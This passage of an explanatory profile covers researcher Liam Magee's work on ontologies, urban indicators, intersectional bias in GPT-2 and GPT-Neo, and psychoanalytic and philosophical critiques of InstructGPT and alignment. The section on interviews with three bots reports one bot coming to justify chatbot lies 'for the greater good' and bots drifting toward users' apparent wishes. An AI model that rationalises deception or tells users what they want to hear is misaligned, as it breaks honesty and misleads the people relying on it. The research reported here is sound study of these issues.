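# Liam Magee: from knowledge systems to critical studies of language models

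## Who is Liam Magee, and what did he do in software and knowledge systems?

Liam Magee is an Australian social researcher who worked in software before he became an academic. Since 2024 he has been a professor at the College of Education of the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. In debates about AI, he is probably best known for papers he wrote with Vanicka Arora, Luke Munn and others, which use sociology and psychoanalysis to study language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In a short interview when he arrived in Illinois, the University of Illinois College of Education's *Liam Magee* (2024), he described his research as a study of the changes, bad and good, that generative AI brings about. The bad ones included algorithmic bias, misinformation and plagiarism, and the good ones included fairer learning and new ways of doing research.

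His first academic work was on the Semantic Web, a programme for publishing data on the web in a form whose meaning machines can process. He argued that systems for organising knowledge carry the assumptions of the people who build and use them, and that anyone joining two such systems has to identify those assumptions. His later writing on language models starts from a similar suspicion.

### From Melbourne to Illinois

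Magee finished a Bachelor of Arts in English and philosophy at the University of Melbourne in 1997 and a PhD at RMIT University, also in Melbourne, in 2010, according to *Associate Professor Liam Magee*, a staff profile from his previous job at Western Sydney University. According to The Org, a website of company staff lists, he co-founded a firm called BiziWorks in 1999 and was its technical director until 2004, then worked from 2005 to 2009 as a technical consultant for Common Ground Research Networks, an academic publisher. His university profiles mention neither job, so The Org is the only source for these titles and dates. He later wrote a book with Common Ground's Bill Cope, which makes the second job credible.

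The Org also lists his PhD as sociology, while both universities list it as "Global Studies, Social Sciences and Planning". The longer label is close to the name of an RMIT school of that period, so the two labels probably describe the same degree. The universities' version is safer to cite.

From 2010 to 2014 he was a research fellow at RMIT. He then spent about ten years at Western Sydney University's Institute for Culture and Society, where he studied cities, data and disability. He was a senior research fellow there in August 2019, according to Metropolis' *Liam Magee*, a profile on a website about urban projects. He left as a principal research fellow. The University of Illinois College of Education's *16 Scholars Join Education at Illinois in 2024* (2024) lists him as joining that year as a professor in the department of Education Policy, Organization and Leadership.

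Western Sydney University's staff directory still lists Magee in his old job as an associate professor. So does *Assoc Prof Liam Magee*, a page from ADM+S, the Australian research centre on automated decision-making to which he belonged. Magee refers to the Sydney post in the past tense in the Illinois interview.

### What the Semantic Web was for

Early web search matched strings of characters. In *Ontologies on the Semantic Web*, Legg gives the example of a person who wants to read about turkeys, the birds, and gets many irrelevant pages because matching letters cannot distinguish the bird from the country.

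In 2001, Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web, and several colleagues proposed as a remedy an extension of the web "in which information is given well-defined meaning", as quoted in *Toward an Epistemic Web*. People who publish documents would add structured descriptions to them, and programs could then find documents by subject and draw inferences from their contents. The descriptions use two formal languages. RDF, the Resource Description Framework, breaks information into short statements with a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Ankara is the capital of Turkey". OWL, the Web Ontology Language, lets people add general rules, such as that the capital of a country is a city. A program with both can conclude that Ankara is a city, even though nobody wrote that down. The developers expected a second revolution on the scale of the web itself, but Legg observed that uptake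 had so far come nowhere near that.

A set of terms and rules of this kind is called an ontology. Philosophers use the word for the study of what exists, but in computing it means a formal list of the kinds of things in a domain and the relations between them. The computer scientist Tom Gruber wrote in *Toward principles for the design of ontologies used for knowledge sharing* that an ontology consists of names for the classes, relations and functions that a program can represent, text that explains each name to human readers, and formal axioms that limit how the names may be interpreted and combined. Magee opened *Frameworks for knowledge representation*, a 2011 book chapter, with Gruber's short definition of an ontology, "an explicit specification of a conceptualization", and a remark by the philosopher Ian Hacking that he had "always disliked the word".

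When two groups have built separate ontologies for overlapping material, they have trouble exchanging data. Computer scientists responded with ontology matching, software that compares two ontologies and proposes which of their terms correspond.

### Assumptions behind the categories

Magee's doctoral thesis addressed the part of this problem that matching software leaves out. MIT Solve's *Liam Magee* summarises its subject as the importance of cultural assumptions in interconnected knowledge systems, including the Semantic Web. He set out the argument at length a year after the thesis in *Towards A Semantic Web* (2011), a 544-page book written with Cope and Kalantzis. It is about new ways of documenting academic knowledge in digital form, which the three call semantic publishing. Western Sydney University's publication list credits Magee with eight of the book's fifteen chapters.

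Magee begins from the word "data", which is Latin for "things given". He argues that knowledge systems "always carry with them the assumptions of cultures that design and use them", although people tend to talk about databases as neutral containers for given facts. Somebody decided which differences deserved a category, and a group with other work to do might have decided otherwise.

In *On commensurability*, Magee (2011) examines commensurability, which is how far two knowledge systems can be translated into each other, given the assumptions behind each. He argues that judging this requires comparing the "constellation of beliefs, assumptions, commitments, intentions, structures and practices" of the people responsible for the systems. The systems themselves don't contain everything relevant; if they did, matching software would be enough. He calls the group that shares such a constellation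 a culture, which may be as small as one organisation or span the globe.

Magee acknowledges that the idea has precedents. Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, held that scientists work inside paradigms, shared models of what a good problem and a good solution look like. Michel Foucault wrote of epistemes, the unstated conditions that determine what can count as knowledge in a given period. W. V. O. Quine wrote of conceptual schemes, the frameworks of concepts through which people sort their experience. Magee's cultures are similar but smaller and more ordinary, and he admits that the entity is "amorphous".

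Magee's argument is weakest where it moves from "outside the system" to "a culture". The software might lack only good documentation, which a project team could supply by noting why it defined a term as it did, without any talk of paradigms. Magee has a partial reply, since his list includes intentions and practices, which people often never write down. A different objection comes from the philosopher Donald Davidson, who argued in the 1970s that a wholly untranslatable conceptual scheme makes no sense, because nobody could recognise it as a scheme. This is a bigger problem for Kuhn's stronger claims than for Magee, who needs only the claim that some pairs of systems take more work to translate than others.

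In his case study *Upper-level ontologies*, Magee looked at ontologies that define the most abstract concepts, such as space, time and quality. Their designers meant them as a common source of basic terms for specialised ontologies, so that systems built on them would fit together. But within ten years different groups had produced several overlapping upper-level ontologies. Builders first had to choose between them, so the lack of a common standard recurred at a more abstract level.

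Magee's chapter *Describing knowledge domains* turns to biology, a field with more money and more practical pressure. It examines vocabularies for clinical terms, genes and proteins that government, universities and companies had jointly funded. The chapter compares the cultures of biologists and ontology builders, and ends with the compromises people reach in practice. This is a useful corrective to the more philosophical chapters because it suggests that groups with different assumptions can still agree on a shared vocabulary.

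Another chapter, *Contemporary dilemmas*, compares the Semantic Web with ordinary table-based databases. Magee categorized the differences between the two and applied the categories to technologists' online writing. He then related both kinds of system to the political and economic order of late capitalism. He called these links "suggestive correlations", and they don't support a much stronger claim.

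### A framework for practitioners

Magee also wanted to give a tool to practitioners who had to merge systems on a budget. He described it in *A Framework for Assessing Commensurability of Semantic Web Ontologies*, a 2010 journal article that followed a conference paper with the same title, Magee (2009). Both came out of a joint project between RMIT and Fuji Xerox Australia on standards for document management and publishing.

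In this procedure, Magee asks anyone who has to connect two ontologies to describe the culture behind each one before mapping concepts one by one, which is where they would normally start. The descriptions draw on background and tacit knowledge that matching software cannot access. The person then compares the two descriptions, judges whether the ontologies are broadly commensurable, and uses that judgement to estimate what an adequate translation would cost, how much of the material it could cover and whether it is feasible at all. The comparison covers the constellation of beliefs, commitments, intentions and practices described in the theoretical chapter, which the book's next chapter defines more precisely under the heading "ontological cultures".

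A finding of low commensurability therefore predicts that translating between the two ontologies will take a lot of work or be only partial, and may not be worth attempting. It does not mean that either ontology is bad.

For example, a publisher and a printing firm might both keep records of the same novel, which exists as a hardback, a second printing of that hardback and an e-book. The publisher's ontology might have a class called Edition, meaning a version of the text with its own product number, while the printer's might have a class called Job, meaning a print run billed on one invoice.

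| Item | Publisher's ontology | Printer's ontology |
|---|---|---|
| Hardback, first printing | Edition 1 | Job 1 |
| Hardback, second printing | Edition 1 | Job 2 |
| E-book | Edition 2 | no entry |

Editions in a publisher's database and jobs in a printer's database both have a title, a date and a page count, so matching software could plausibly propose that they are the same thing. This works for the first printing. But a second printing is a new job for the same edition, so the publisher's database would gain an edition that does not exist. In the other direction, the printer's database would list the e-book as a job, although there is nothing to print.

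Some of Magee's headings explain the mismatch. The publisher's intention is to track rights and royalties, and its practice is to treat an unchanged text as one product however often it is printed. The printer's intention is to schedule machines and bill customers, and the content of the pages hardly matters for that. Commensurability is low, and the two firms should budget for the work of reconciling their systems. Somebody has to add a class for printings beneath Edition, decide where the e-books belong, and ask staff at both firms what they mean by a date. Commensurability between two publishers would be high, even if one used Edition where the other used Product. A comparison of names would find no match, but both would sort the novel in the same way, and a clerk could write out the translation in an afternoon.

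Magee turned the framework into an online toolkit and piloted it with a small group, who used the software and then evaluated it with scores and comments. Their responses are evidence about whether people could use the tool and found it sensible. Checking the accuracy of its estimates would require comparing them with the hours that real translation projects later took.

In 2010 Magee wrote that matching methods, being algorithmic, had no access to background information about the ontologies they examined. That premise is now only partly true. A present-day language model has learned a great deal about publishers and printers from its training text, and could probably distinguish a job from an edition. But its training text won't include what the staff of a particular firm never wrote down.

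### Rival formats, and the link with Cope and Kalantzis

Magee returned to competing standards in 2014 with "What's in a Word™? When one electronic document format standard is not enough", an article written with J. Thom for *Information Technology and People*, according to Western Sydney University's publication list. The best-known rivals of those years were OpenDocument, a format associated with free office software, and Microsoft's Office Open XML. OpenDocument became an international standard in 2006 and Office Open XML in 2008. Both can store the same letter or report, but they use different vocabularies for the parts of a document, so offices that exchanged files had to deal with the differences between two approved standards.

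Meanwhile, he continued his technical work on knowledge systems. With Thom and others, he published on browsers for semantic data in 2012 and on ways to rank facts in DBpedia, a database that volunteers extract from Wikipedia, in 2014. Papers from 2012 and 2016 used ontologies to organise sustainability indicators, connecting this work to his research on cities.

Magee wrote *Towards a Semantic Web* with Bill Cope and Mary Kalantzis, who are both education scholars. According to the book's author notes, Kalantzis was dean of the College of Education at Illinois when it appeared, and Magee was leading research projects at RMIT. Cope was affiliated with both the University of Illinois and Common Ground Publishing. One chapter uses the publisher's Common Ground Markup Language, a scheme for tagging the parts of a text, as its example of how to align different tagging schemes.

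Common Ground therefore does connect Magee to Illinois, though this is not evidence of how he came to be appointed there. If The Org has the dates right, he was a consultant at Common Ground until shortly before the book came out. By December 2024, when the University of Illinois College of Education (2024) interviewed Kalantzis about AI in schools, she was a professor in the department he had just joined.

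### Three terms for the later work

Magee turned next to language models. Unlike an ontology, a language model contains no list that a critic can read line by line. It is a neural network, a program made of many adjustable numbers, that developers have trained to predict text, which also enables it to generate text. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is further training in which people rate a model's answers and developers adjust the model towards the higher-rated ones. Alignment means making an AI system behave as its designers, its users or society want. Magee and his co-authors study it as the imposition of norms.

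## What did he study in cities, data and disability, and how did he come to language models?

In the ten years between his book on the Semantic Web and his 2021 paper on bias in language models, Magee mostly studied cities, digital life and disability, nearly always as part of a team. Across these subjects, he kept returning to his earlier question of who chooses the categories. When he turned to language models, he worked with two colleagues from these years, the disability researcher Karen Soldatic and the computer scientist Lida Ghahremanlou.

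### Measuring cities

At RMIT, Magee worked with Paul James, Andy Scerri and others on Circles of Sustainability, a method for judging how well a city or organisation is doing. James, Magee and colleagues set it out in their book *Urban Sustainability in Theory and Practice* (2014). They criticise the triple bottom line, an accounting approach in which an organisation reports its social and environmental results alongside its financial ones. In their view, this reduces the environment to a side effect of the economy and social questions to background. Their framework has four domains: economics, ecology, politics and culture.

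The procedure is more unusual than the list of domains. *Sustainability needs a holistic approach*, a page on the Circles of Sustainability website, describes a process for choosing indicators instead of providing a ready-made set. A council worried about housing, say, would agree on a general goal, break it into narrower issues, and only then choose figures to track and targets to meet. But two towns that choose their own measures may end up with figures nobody can compare.

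Ghahremanlou worked on this drawback with Magee and James Thom, a computer scientist at RMIT. They started in 2012 with *An ontology derived from heterogeneous sustainability indicator set documents*, a formal scheme for describing indicators from different sources. Their later manuscript, *Development and Evaluation of a Software System for Engaged Sustainability Reporting*, describes software they built to hold both local and international indicators, and cites Magee's work on commensurability as a parallel argument. Users could browse the indicators in a table or in a circle divided into the four domains. Most people in the user study preferred the circle, although the table was simpler and made keyword searches easier. This is evidence about how to display indicators, not about whether two indicators with similar names measure the same thing.

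Magee also built a teaching tool, Fierce Planet, which runs agent-based models. These simulate many individual actors following simple rules to show their combined effects. In *Fierce planet*, Richardson, Magee and Pepperell (2015) planned to start students on models with two to four variables, in the style of Thomas Malthus, who feared that population would outgrow food. Students would then move to the eight-variable model behind *The Limits to Growth*, a famous 1972 report, and see how much a model's results depend on what the modeller includes. A year later, in *The lucky country vs. a fierce planet*, Magee, Richardson and Pepperell (2016) argued that simulation could give undergraduates a practical introduction to social theory. The 2015 paper only outlined a pilot study of whether the tool helped students, so its value for teaching was still unproven.

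### Digital life and encrypted data

In Sydney, Magee joined a project that applied the same four domains to life online. Western Sydney University's *Cultivating Digital Capacities* describes a plan to use case studies and a survey of 2,000 people to measure how well Australian families could benefit from being connected. Amanda Third led the team, and Google Australia was a partner.

The categories kept going out of date. In *Addressing a volatile subject*, Magee, Kearney and colleagues (2020) give the example of a 1990s study of browsing and searching, which would have needed new questions about blogging and gaming in the 2000s and about mobile devices in the 2010s. They propose instead to study "digital capacity", which covers both what devices can do and what people can do with them. Researchers could, for instance, keep asking whether people can get help from a neighbour online while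 changing the list of services the question mentions. The team illustrated the approach with data from a pilot study. It is a compromise, since every revision that makes a survey more current also makes it harder to compare with the previous one, and they accept that researchers need some stable definitions.

Magee's work with the media theorist Ned Rossiter was more historical. In *Habits of data and labour in warehousing*, Magee and Rossiter (2021) describe the warehouse as a place that made habits accountable through packing routines and stock ledgers. They then follow the building's conversion into the data centre, where the habits are those of data.

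The most technical work of these years was on privacy. Munn, Hristova and Magee (2019), in *Clouded data*, use their title in two senses: companies move personal data to the cloud to extract value from it, and then cloud it with encryption to protect it. They compare four techniques, each of which asks people to trust something different:

- A public blockchain is a shared record that anyone can inspect, and it relies on pseudonyms and on having no central owner.
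- Differential privacy adds random noise to statistics so that nobody can tell whether a given person is in the data, but a trusted curator still holds the originals.
- Multiparty computation splits data into meaningless pieces and spreads them over several servers.
- Homomorphic encryption allows a computer to calculate with encrypted numbers, so that only the owner of the key can read the result.

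They then tried two of these on invented data. In the first trial, a clinic sends encrypted blood pressure readings to an online service to find out whether one patient's is unusually high. The software could not take square roots or compare two encrypted numbers, so the clinic had to decrypt the results and do the last step itself. Averaging only 25 readings took 4,824 times as long with encryption. In the second trial, a business school matches 1,000 survey responses to encrypted enrolment records and gets average answers by postcode without seeing any student's record.

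Munn and colleagues conclude that such tools could weaken privacy as a political argument. Privacy law protects identifiable individuals. If nobody sees an individual's record, the usual objection to collecting and combining data loses its force, yet the results can still affect people as a group. The business school might learn that students from one suburb feel badly prepared for work, and use this for or against them, although they never agreed to be studied by suburb. Munn and colleagues call groups that a database query creates in this way "combinatorial publics".

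The argument about groups would get stronger as encryption got faster. Their other worry, that only large data centres would have the resources for the computation, depends on the software being slow, and their test was a simple one on a small server. They also disclose that their university was a partner of a subsidiary of NTT, which made the software in the second trial. NTT paid them nothing, but the partnership prompted the university to fund the research.

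### Disability, migration and Microsoft

From 2017, Magee studied disability among migrants in Liverpool, in western Sydney, with Soldatic and James. A larger project followed. Western Sydney University's *Enabling Disability* dates it from June 2020 to June 2025 and describes its subject as autonomous technologies and culturally and linguistically diverse ("CaLD") people with disability. James led the project, its funders included the Australian Research Council and Microsoft, and a migrant resource centre and a disability and aged care provider were among its partners. In 2023, Soldatic and Magee co-wrote a series of short life stories, such as *Gaming, Driving & Independence*, some of which have editions with AI-generated image descriptions.

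This research considers disability and migration together, while official categories tend to separate them. A disability service counts impairments and a migration service counts countries of origin, so a deaf refugee appears in both systems, but neither records that the person is both deaf and a refugee. Soldatic and Magee applied this point in their work on language models, where they wrote that combinations of gender, race, religion and disability produce specific disadvantages that institutions rarely acknowledge.

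Ghahremanlou, an investigator on the project, had already worked with Magee on sustainability indicators, so she is a direct link between his work on ontologies and his first experiments on language models. According to Toronto Metropolitan University's *Lida (Jones) Ghahremanlou, Ph.D*, she received her doctorate from RMIT in 2014 and worked at IBM Research from 2012 to 2016 and at Microsoft from 2018. The indicator manuscript lists her at IBM, and the bias paper lists her at Microsoft. ADM+S's *Lida Ghahremanlou* describes her as a research partner of Western Sydney University.

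### 280 ways to describe a person

Intersectional bias is bias against a combination of social categories that cannot be inferred from the bias against each category alone. The idea comes from the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw, who wrote about the position of Black women. In *Intersectional Bias in Causal Language Models* (2021), Magee, Ghahremanlou, Soldatic and the migration researcher Shanthi Robertson looked for it in the sentences that language models generate.

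They combined seven religious markers, four gender markers and ten disability markers into 280 short prompts, such as "An autistic Muslim man". The religion and disability markers each included a "no marker" option. Eight models each wrote 100 sentences from every prompt, 224,000 in all. Four were versions of OpenAI's GPT-2 and four of GPT-Neo, an open imitation of GPT-3. The models had between 124 million and 2.7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model. A separate program scored each sentence for sentiment, from 0 for negative to 1 for positive.

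The fairness test is called demographic parity. Take two prompts, *x* and *x′*, that differ only in a marker, such as "Muslim" and "Buddhist". A model passes if the sentiment scores of its sentences have the same distribution for both, within a margin of error:

P(*x*) ≈ P(*x′*)

The team compared averages with standard statistical tests and counted a difference as bias if it would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times. With so many sentences, even a small gap can count as bias, so the standard is demanding for a model to meet. It also doesn't take into account who holds power in society, so a model can be "biased" against men.

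They tested four hypotheses: that models are biased on single categories, that some bias against combinations cannot be inferred from the single categories, that larger models are less biased, and that more varied training data reduces bias.

The models were clearly biased on single categories. These are average scores over all eight:

| Category | Highest marker | No specific marker | Lowest marker |
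|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | transgender person, 0.31 | person, 0.32 | man, 0.22 |
| Religion | Buddhist, 0.37 | 0.23 | Muslim, 0.21 |
| Disability | with Down syndrome, 0.34 | 0.31 | disabled, 0.22 |

The gender result depended on how the prompts began. When the team put "Once upon a time" in front of the prompts for the smallest GPT-2, "man" went from the lowest score to the highest, while "Muslim" stayed at the bottom and "Buddhist" at the top. Magee and colleagues therefore distinguish weak biases, which depend on context, from strong ones, which persist when it changes. This distinction is one of the most useful ideas in the paper, although they tested it with only a few such openings.

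### Do the combinations add anything?

The evidence for intersectional bias is weaker. Nineteen prompts with three markers scored lower than each of their markers did alone. The paper reports this as 8.8 per cent of 252 prompts, but 19 is 8.8 per cent of 216, which is also the number of prompts that name both a religion and a disability.

Adding up the effects of the separate words could explain most of the nineteen. The average score over all prompts was 0.28. "Man" and "disabled" each scored 0.06 below that, and "Muslim" scored 0.07 below. Subtracting all three deficits from the average predicts 0.09 for "A disabled Muslim man", and the actual score was 0.10. Magee and colleagues write of a "multiplying effect", but addition is enough to explain the score for this prompt.

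The prompts "A blind Hindu woman" and "A deaf Hindu woman" are harder to explain away. Both scored 0.16, lower than prompts with any one or two of their markers. Addition predicts 0.22 for the first and 0.20 for the second. The team called such cases rare, at under one per cent, and judged the hypothesis only partly confirmed, which seems right.

Averages also hide differences in content. The team extracted the most typical words from the sentences about "A blind Muslim man", one of the lowest-scoring prompts, and found words about police, attacks, prison and mosques, but none about blindness. For "A Jewish woman with quadriplegia" the words were mostly medical, and for "A Buddhist person with Down syndrome" they included meditation, teaching and family. So the sentences can reflect one marker and leave out another, which a sentiment score cannot show.

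Larger models and better data did not solve the problem. Larger models produced slightly more positive sentences on average (0.29 against 0.27), but the gaps between markers mostly stayed the same or grew. GPT-Neo's developers trained it on a collection twenty times the size of GPT-2's, which they had examined for gender and religious bias. GPT-Neo scored higher than GPT-2 overall (0.30 against 0.26), but "transgender person" prompts fell by an average of 49 places in the ranking of 280.

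### How far to trust the scores

The program that scored the sentences is itself a language model, and may have learned to treat the word "Muslim" as negative. Magee and colleagues knew this, so they scored sentences both with and without the original prompt, tried five sentiment measures, and had people review the output of an alternative program, which proved less accurate. Removing the prompt is a sensible but partial check, because a continuation may still contain words such as "mosque" or "wheelchair" that could lower the score in the same way.

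A sentence can also be negative without being prejudiced. One GPT-Neo model wrote about a deaf Muslim person who was suing the city of Melbourne after an assault, which is negative but not hostile to the victim. The variables the team examined, including the presence of each type of marker, sentence length and model size, together explained only 7 per cent of the variation in scores. Sentence length mattered more than any social category.

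The models were small by today's standards and weren't trained with human feedback to behave as assistants, so a score of 0.21 for "Muslim" is little evidence of how a chatbot would behave in 2026. The practical problem of testing combinations remains. Adding ten nationalities to the experiment would turn 280 prompts into 2,800, but a developer who tests only single categories could miss a case like the blind Hindu woman.

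As a quick fix, the team tried putting three sentences about an unspecified person before "A disabled Muslim man". This raised the average score from 0.118 to 0.478 in a sample of ten, but the model then largely copied those sentences. Magee and colleagues object to another possible fix, steering users from "disabled person", which scored badly, to "person with a disability". They argue that some disabled people prefer the first form, and that software that discourages it would create a new barrier.

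The team preferred remedies that give the people described more say. Communities could rate, tag and correct the texts that developers use for training, much as residents choose their own indicators in Circles of Sustainability. The team also suggested that a model should answer a standard question, "Who am I talking to?", with an account of its training and likely biases. That account would need to come from the developers' test results, since a model generates descriptions of itself in the same way as its other text.

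## What do Magee and his co-authors argue about language models and alignment?

The models in the 2021 bias study could finish a sentence but were poor at conversation. A year later, OpenAI's InstructGPT, a close relative of ChatGPT, could answer questions about itself for dozens of turns. Magee began interviewing it with Vanicka Arora and Luke Munn, and the three read its answers roughly as a psychoanalyst would read a patient's. They argue that developers who align a model impose the norms of a company and its customers on language that came from a great many other people, and that those norms fit the language badly. Magee took this argument further with Tsvetelina Hristova and Karen Soldatic.

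Arora trained as an architect and studies heritage. In *(Re)Building Heritage Futures*, she described her research on the rebuilding of Bhaktapur, a city in Nepal. She was then a doctoral candidate at Magee's institute in Sydney. In *Reconstruction of heritage in Bhaktapur, Nepal* (Arora, 2022), she thanked three doctoral supervisors, and Magee was not one of them. The University of Stirling lists her as a lecturer in heritage.

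Munn writes about digital cultures and had already worked with Hristova and Magee on encrypted data. An author page, meson press' *Luke Munn*, lists him as a doctoral candidate at the same Sydney institute, which probably explains how the three came to work together. He has since moved to Queensland, and the University of Queensland's *Dr Luke Munn* lists six monographs, including *Automation is a Myth*, and a research fellowship on platform labour from 2026 to 2030.

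### A case history of InstructGPT

In *Structured Like a Language Model*, Magee, Arora and Munn (2022) borrow the form of the psychoanalytic case history, which starts with the patient's background. Their central idea is the automated subject, a language model that they treat as if it had a divided self, knowing that this is a fiction. The title plays on the French psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan's remark that the unconscious is structured like a language. The paper appeared as a preprint in December 2022 and in the journal *Big Data and Society* in 2023.

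Sigmund Freud divided the mind into the id, which contains unconscious wishes; the superego, which contains the prohibitions and ideals a person absorbs from parents and society; and the ego, which has to act in the world while dealing with both. Magee and colleagues match these to three stages in the making of InstructGPT.

The id is the underlying model, GPT-3, which learned to predict text by training on an enormous amount of it, mostly from the web. Magee and his co-authors stress that this text is a distorted sample of humanity. They describe one of the main datasets, which they call "CommonCore", as an archive of posts from the discussion site Reddit. They probably meant Common Crawl, a general archive of web pages, so they overstate Reddit's share of the model's "unconscious".

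The superego is the training that came next. OpenAI hired 40 contractors, who wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts and then rated the program's answers for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. OpenAI used these ratings to build a reward model, a second network that scores answers, and adjusted InstructGPT to score higher. In borderline cases, the contractors had to ask themselves which answer they would rather get from a customer assistant. OpenAI's researchers also compared the contractors' judgements with their own. The researchers therefore passed their norms to the contractors, who passed them to the model, with an imagined customer's preferences as the standard.

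The ego takes shape when somebody uses the program. A programmer writes the bot's instructions and chooses settings such as how random its answers are, the user types something, and a separate OpenAI model checks for sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment.

Magee and colleagues admit that this mapping is loose. They assign the automatic checks to the ego, but in their conclusion they count the same checks among the forces that censor the model, which is the superego's role. They use the comparison to portray a program whose parts came from different people with conflicting wishes.

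### Interviews with three bots

The three researchers connected InstructGPT to Discord, a chat service, and started with unstructured conversations. The bot could refer back to earlier remarks because their software sent up to about 1,500 words of previous exchanges with each new question. It produced life stories, usually of someone in their twenties. It also mixed people up. A bot called Zhang said its partner was named "Zhang" and, 50 exchanges later, said its father had that name.

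They then set up one bot for each quality that OpenAI had asked its contractors to reward. They instructed Zhang to be helpful, Ali to be truthful and Maria to avoid harm. Two of the researchers interviewed every bot, beginning with the same scripted questions about its life and personality.

All three bots followed their instructions at first, but conversation could draw them away from those instructions. Ali's early answers ruled out deception in any scenario, but its later ones accepted that a chatbot's lie could be ethical and justified this by the greater good, a reason the interviewers had not suggested. Maria's answers came to favour telling the truth even when this would do more harm. Ali's truthfulness was also peculiar, because its answers had claimed for a long stretch that it had been in class the week before.

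Magee and colleagues use three psychoanalytic terms to describe what happened. One is repression, which in Freud keeps a wish out of consciousness without destroying it. They use the word to describe how training makes a model less likely to produce false or harmful text, although the model keeps the associations it learned from the web.

In psychoanalysis, transference means that a patient redirects feelings about someone else, often a parent, to the analyst. In the interviews, it means a bot's answers moved from the rules of its training towards the apparent wishes of the person asking. The rules stand for what Lacan called the Big Other, the impersonal authority of law and language. Here it includes OpenAI, its instructions to the contractors, its customers and the critics whose complaints the company was trying to answer.

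The researchers use "countertransference", the term for an analyst's emotional response to a patient, to describe their own response to the bots. They found it easy to imagine that somebody was listening, even though they had read the technical literature and knew better. They held short debriefing sessions after long interviews, and suggest that people who study chatbots need preparation and supervision similar to a counsellor's.

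The bots may have changed position for a simpler reason. A language model predicts its next words from the whole conversation, so if the conversation leans one way, its next answer is more likely to lean that way too. Training in which contractors reward agreeable answers would strengthen this effect. To test whether the conflict with a "superego" mattered, the researchers could have repeated the interviews with the original GPT-3, which had no such training, and checked whether its answers drifted differently. They report no such comparison. The idea of countertransference is easier to defend, because one party is a human with feelings to transfer.

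### Why not just a parrot?

The best-known sceptical account of language models in 2022 came from Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, who had called them "stochastic parrots" the year before. They argued that a model produces fluent text by stringing together likely words, without intention or understanding.

Magee and colleagues depart from this account "at least provisionally", partly because a large model can be versatile and expressive even if it is a parrot with some randomness, and they want to use that in qualitative research. They also think the fiction that the model is a subject will help them examine tone, style and evasion, which bias scores leave out. A bot that answers "I don't know" to a controversial question passes a test for offensive content, but a critic can still ask what the answer avoids and who wanted it avoided.

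They do not think that models are conscious. InstructGPT, they write, has no body, no biography, no lasting memory and no world against which to test its claims. They still describe it as, at root, "a large stochastic word-emitting machine". So their disagreement with Bender is mainly about how scholars should study models and about her sharp line between people and machines, and less about what a model is. Lacan had already compared the memory at work in transference with that of the "thinking-machines" of the 1950s. People who respond to a chatbot as if it were a person are, in a sense, acting automatically too.

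Magee and his co-authors warn that users project a self onto chatbots, but then deliberately do the same themselves. They acknowledge that "automated subject" may be an "anthropomorphic hyperbole" but set the question aside. Readers who know the literature will recognize the fiction, but a user who half believes that the chatbot has feelings might take it as confirmation.

### How a model's truth is put together

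"Truthful" was one of the three words that guided OpenAI's contractors. Munn, Magee and Arora (2023), in *Truth machines*, ask what it could mean for a program with no access to the world outside its data. They take four standard philosophical theories of truth, add a fifth from sociology, and find a place for each in InstructGPT:

| Theory | A statement is true if | Where it enters InstructGPT |
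|---|---|---|
| Consensus | people agree on it | claims that occur often in the training text become likely answers |
| Coherence | it fits with other truths | word prediction favours text that fits what came before |
| Correspondence | it matches reality | contractors compare answers with what they know of the world |
| Pragmatic | it is useful | contractors reward helpful answers |
| Social construction | social relations, including relations of power, have made it count as true | OpenAI chooses the texts, the contractors and their instructions |

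They call the combination the "operationalization of truth". Developers treat the theories as adjustable settings, and what counts as the right setting may depend on safety, efficiency or profit as well as accuracy.

The scheme separates its categories more neatly than the evidence does. As an example of coherence, Magee and his co-authors gave InstructGPT the syllogism about Socrates being a man and all men being mortal, and it completed the last line with "mortal" at a probability of 99.12 per cent. But the syllogism appears in many logic textbooks, so the model could also have produced the answer through repetition, which they class as consensus in their table.

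In a better test, Munn and colleagues gave each available size of GPT-3 and InstructGPT the prompt "Two plus two equals" 100 times and allowed a one-word reply. The larger models were more likely to get the sum wrong, in some cases about a quarter of the time. The suspected cause was George Orwell's novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, in which the Party can make people believe that the answer is five. "One plus one" and "three plus three", which have no such literary history, gave much steadier results. Human feedback removed the error from all but one of the InstructGPT models.

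This is good evidence that the larger models had learned the quotation along with the arithmetic, and that human feedback taught them which one people usually want. It is weaker evidence for any claim about truth itself, because "five" can be a reasonable guess at how a passage continues and still be the wrong answer to a sum.

Another of their examples contains a mistake, because it treats the share of patients who were vaccinated as evidence of whether a vaccine works, which that figure alone can't show. They asked InstructGPT what it tells us about a vaccine if 70 per cent of the people who caught a disease had been vaccinated. InstructGPT suggested that the vaccine was effective. Munn and colleagues call this incoherent and write that a person could infer that the vaccine is ineffective. But in a town of 1,000 where 900 people have had the vaccine, ten people might fall ill, seven of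 them vaccinated. That would be 7 in 900 of the vaccinated and 3 in 100 of the others, so the vaccinated would have fallen ill at about a quarter of the rate of the others. A contractor who reasoned as the three researchers did would have taught the model a mistake, which supports their point that a model's truths depend on who does the rating.

As remedies, they propose that developers add more social checking, for instance by having people and programs verify facts together, and give models a "thicker" reality, such as a simulated world or tests of logical consistency. They also want institutions to design the setting in which a model is used. A hospital should tolerate far less error than an advertising agency, and hospital staff should know when somebody else's judgment must override the model's output.

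The paper ends with *parrhesia*, a Greek term that Michel Foucault discussed in his late lectures. It means frank speech, ideally by a subordinate who risks punishment by telling a powerful person something unwelcome. A chatbot modelled on a customer assistant is far from this ideal, since it risks nothing and its makers want it to please the listener.

### Alignment as the imposing of norms

In *The problem of alignment*, Hristova, Magee and Soldatic (2024) distinguish two senses of "norm". A statistical norm is what usually occurs in the training text, while a social norm is what people find acceptable. The web contains plenty of abuse, so a model that has learned its patterns well may insult users, and developers then have to treat successful learning as a fault.

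Hristova and colleagues trace the problem to a dispute in linguistics after the Second World War. Noam Chomsky held that grammar is a system of abstract rules and that probabilities reveal very little about it. The Moscow School, founded by Soviet linguists and mathematicians in 1956, tried to combine rules with statistics, partly for practical purposes such as machine translation. Mark Dolukhanov, one of the Soviet researchers they discuss, argued that the rules of a language limit which sounds can occur together, and that counting reveals these rules. The linguist Lev Zinder studied what makes some sequences more likely than others. One factor is meaning, which makes "starry night" a probable pair.

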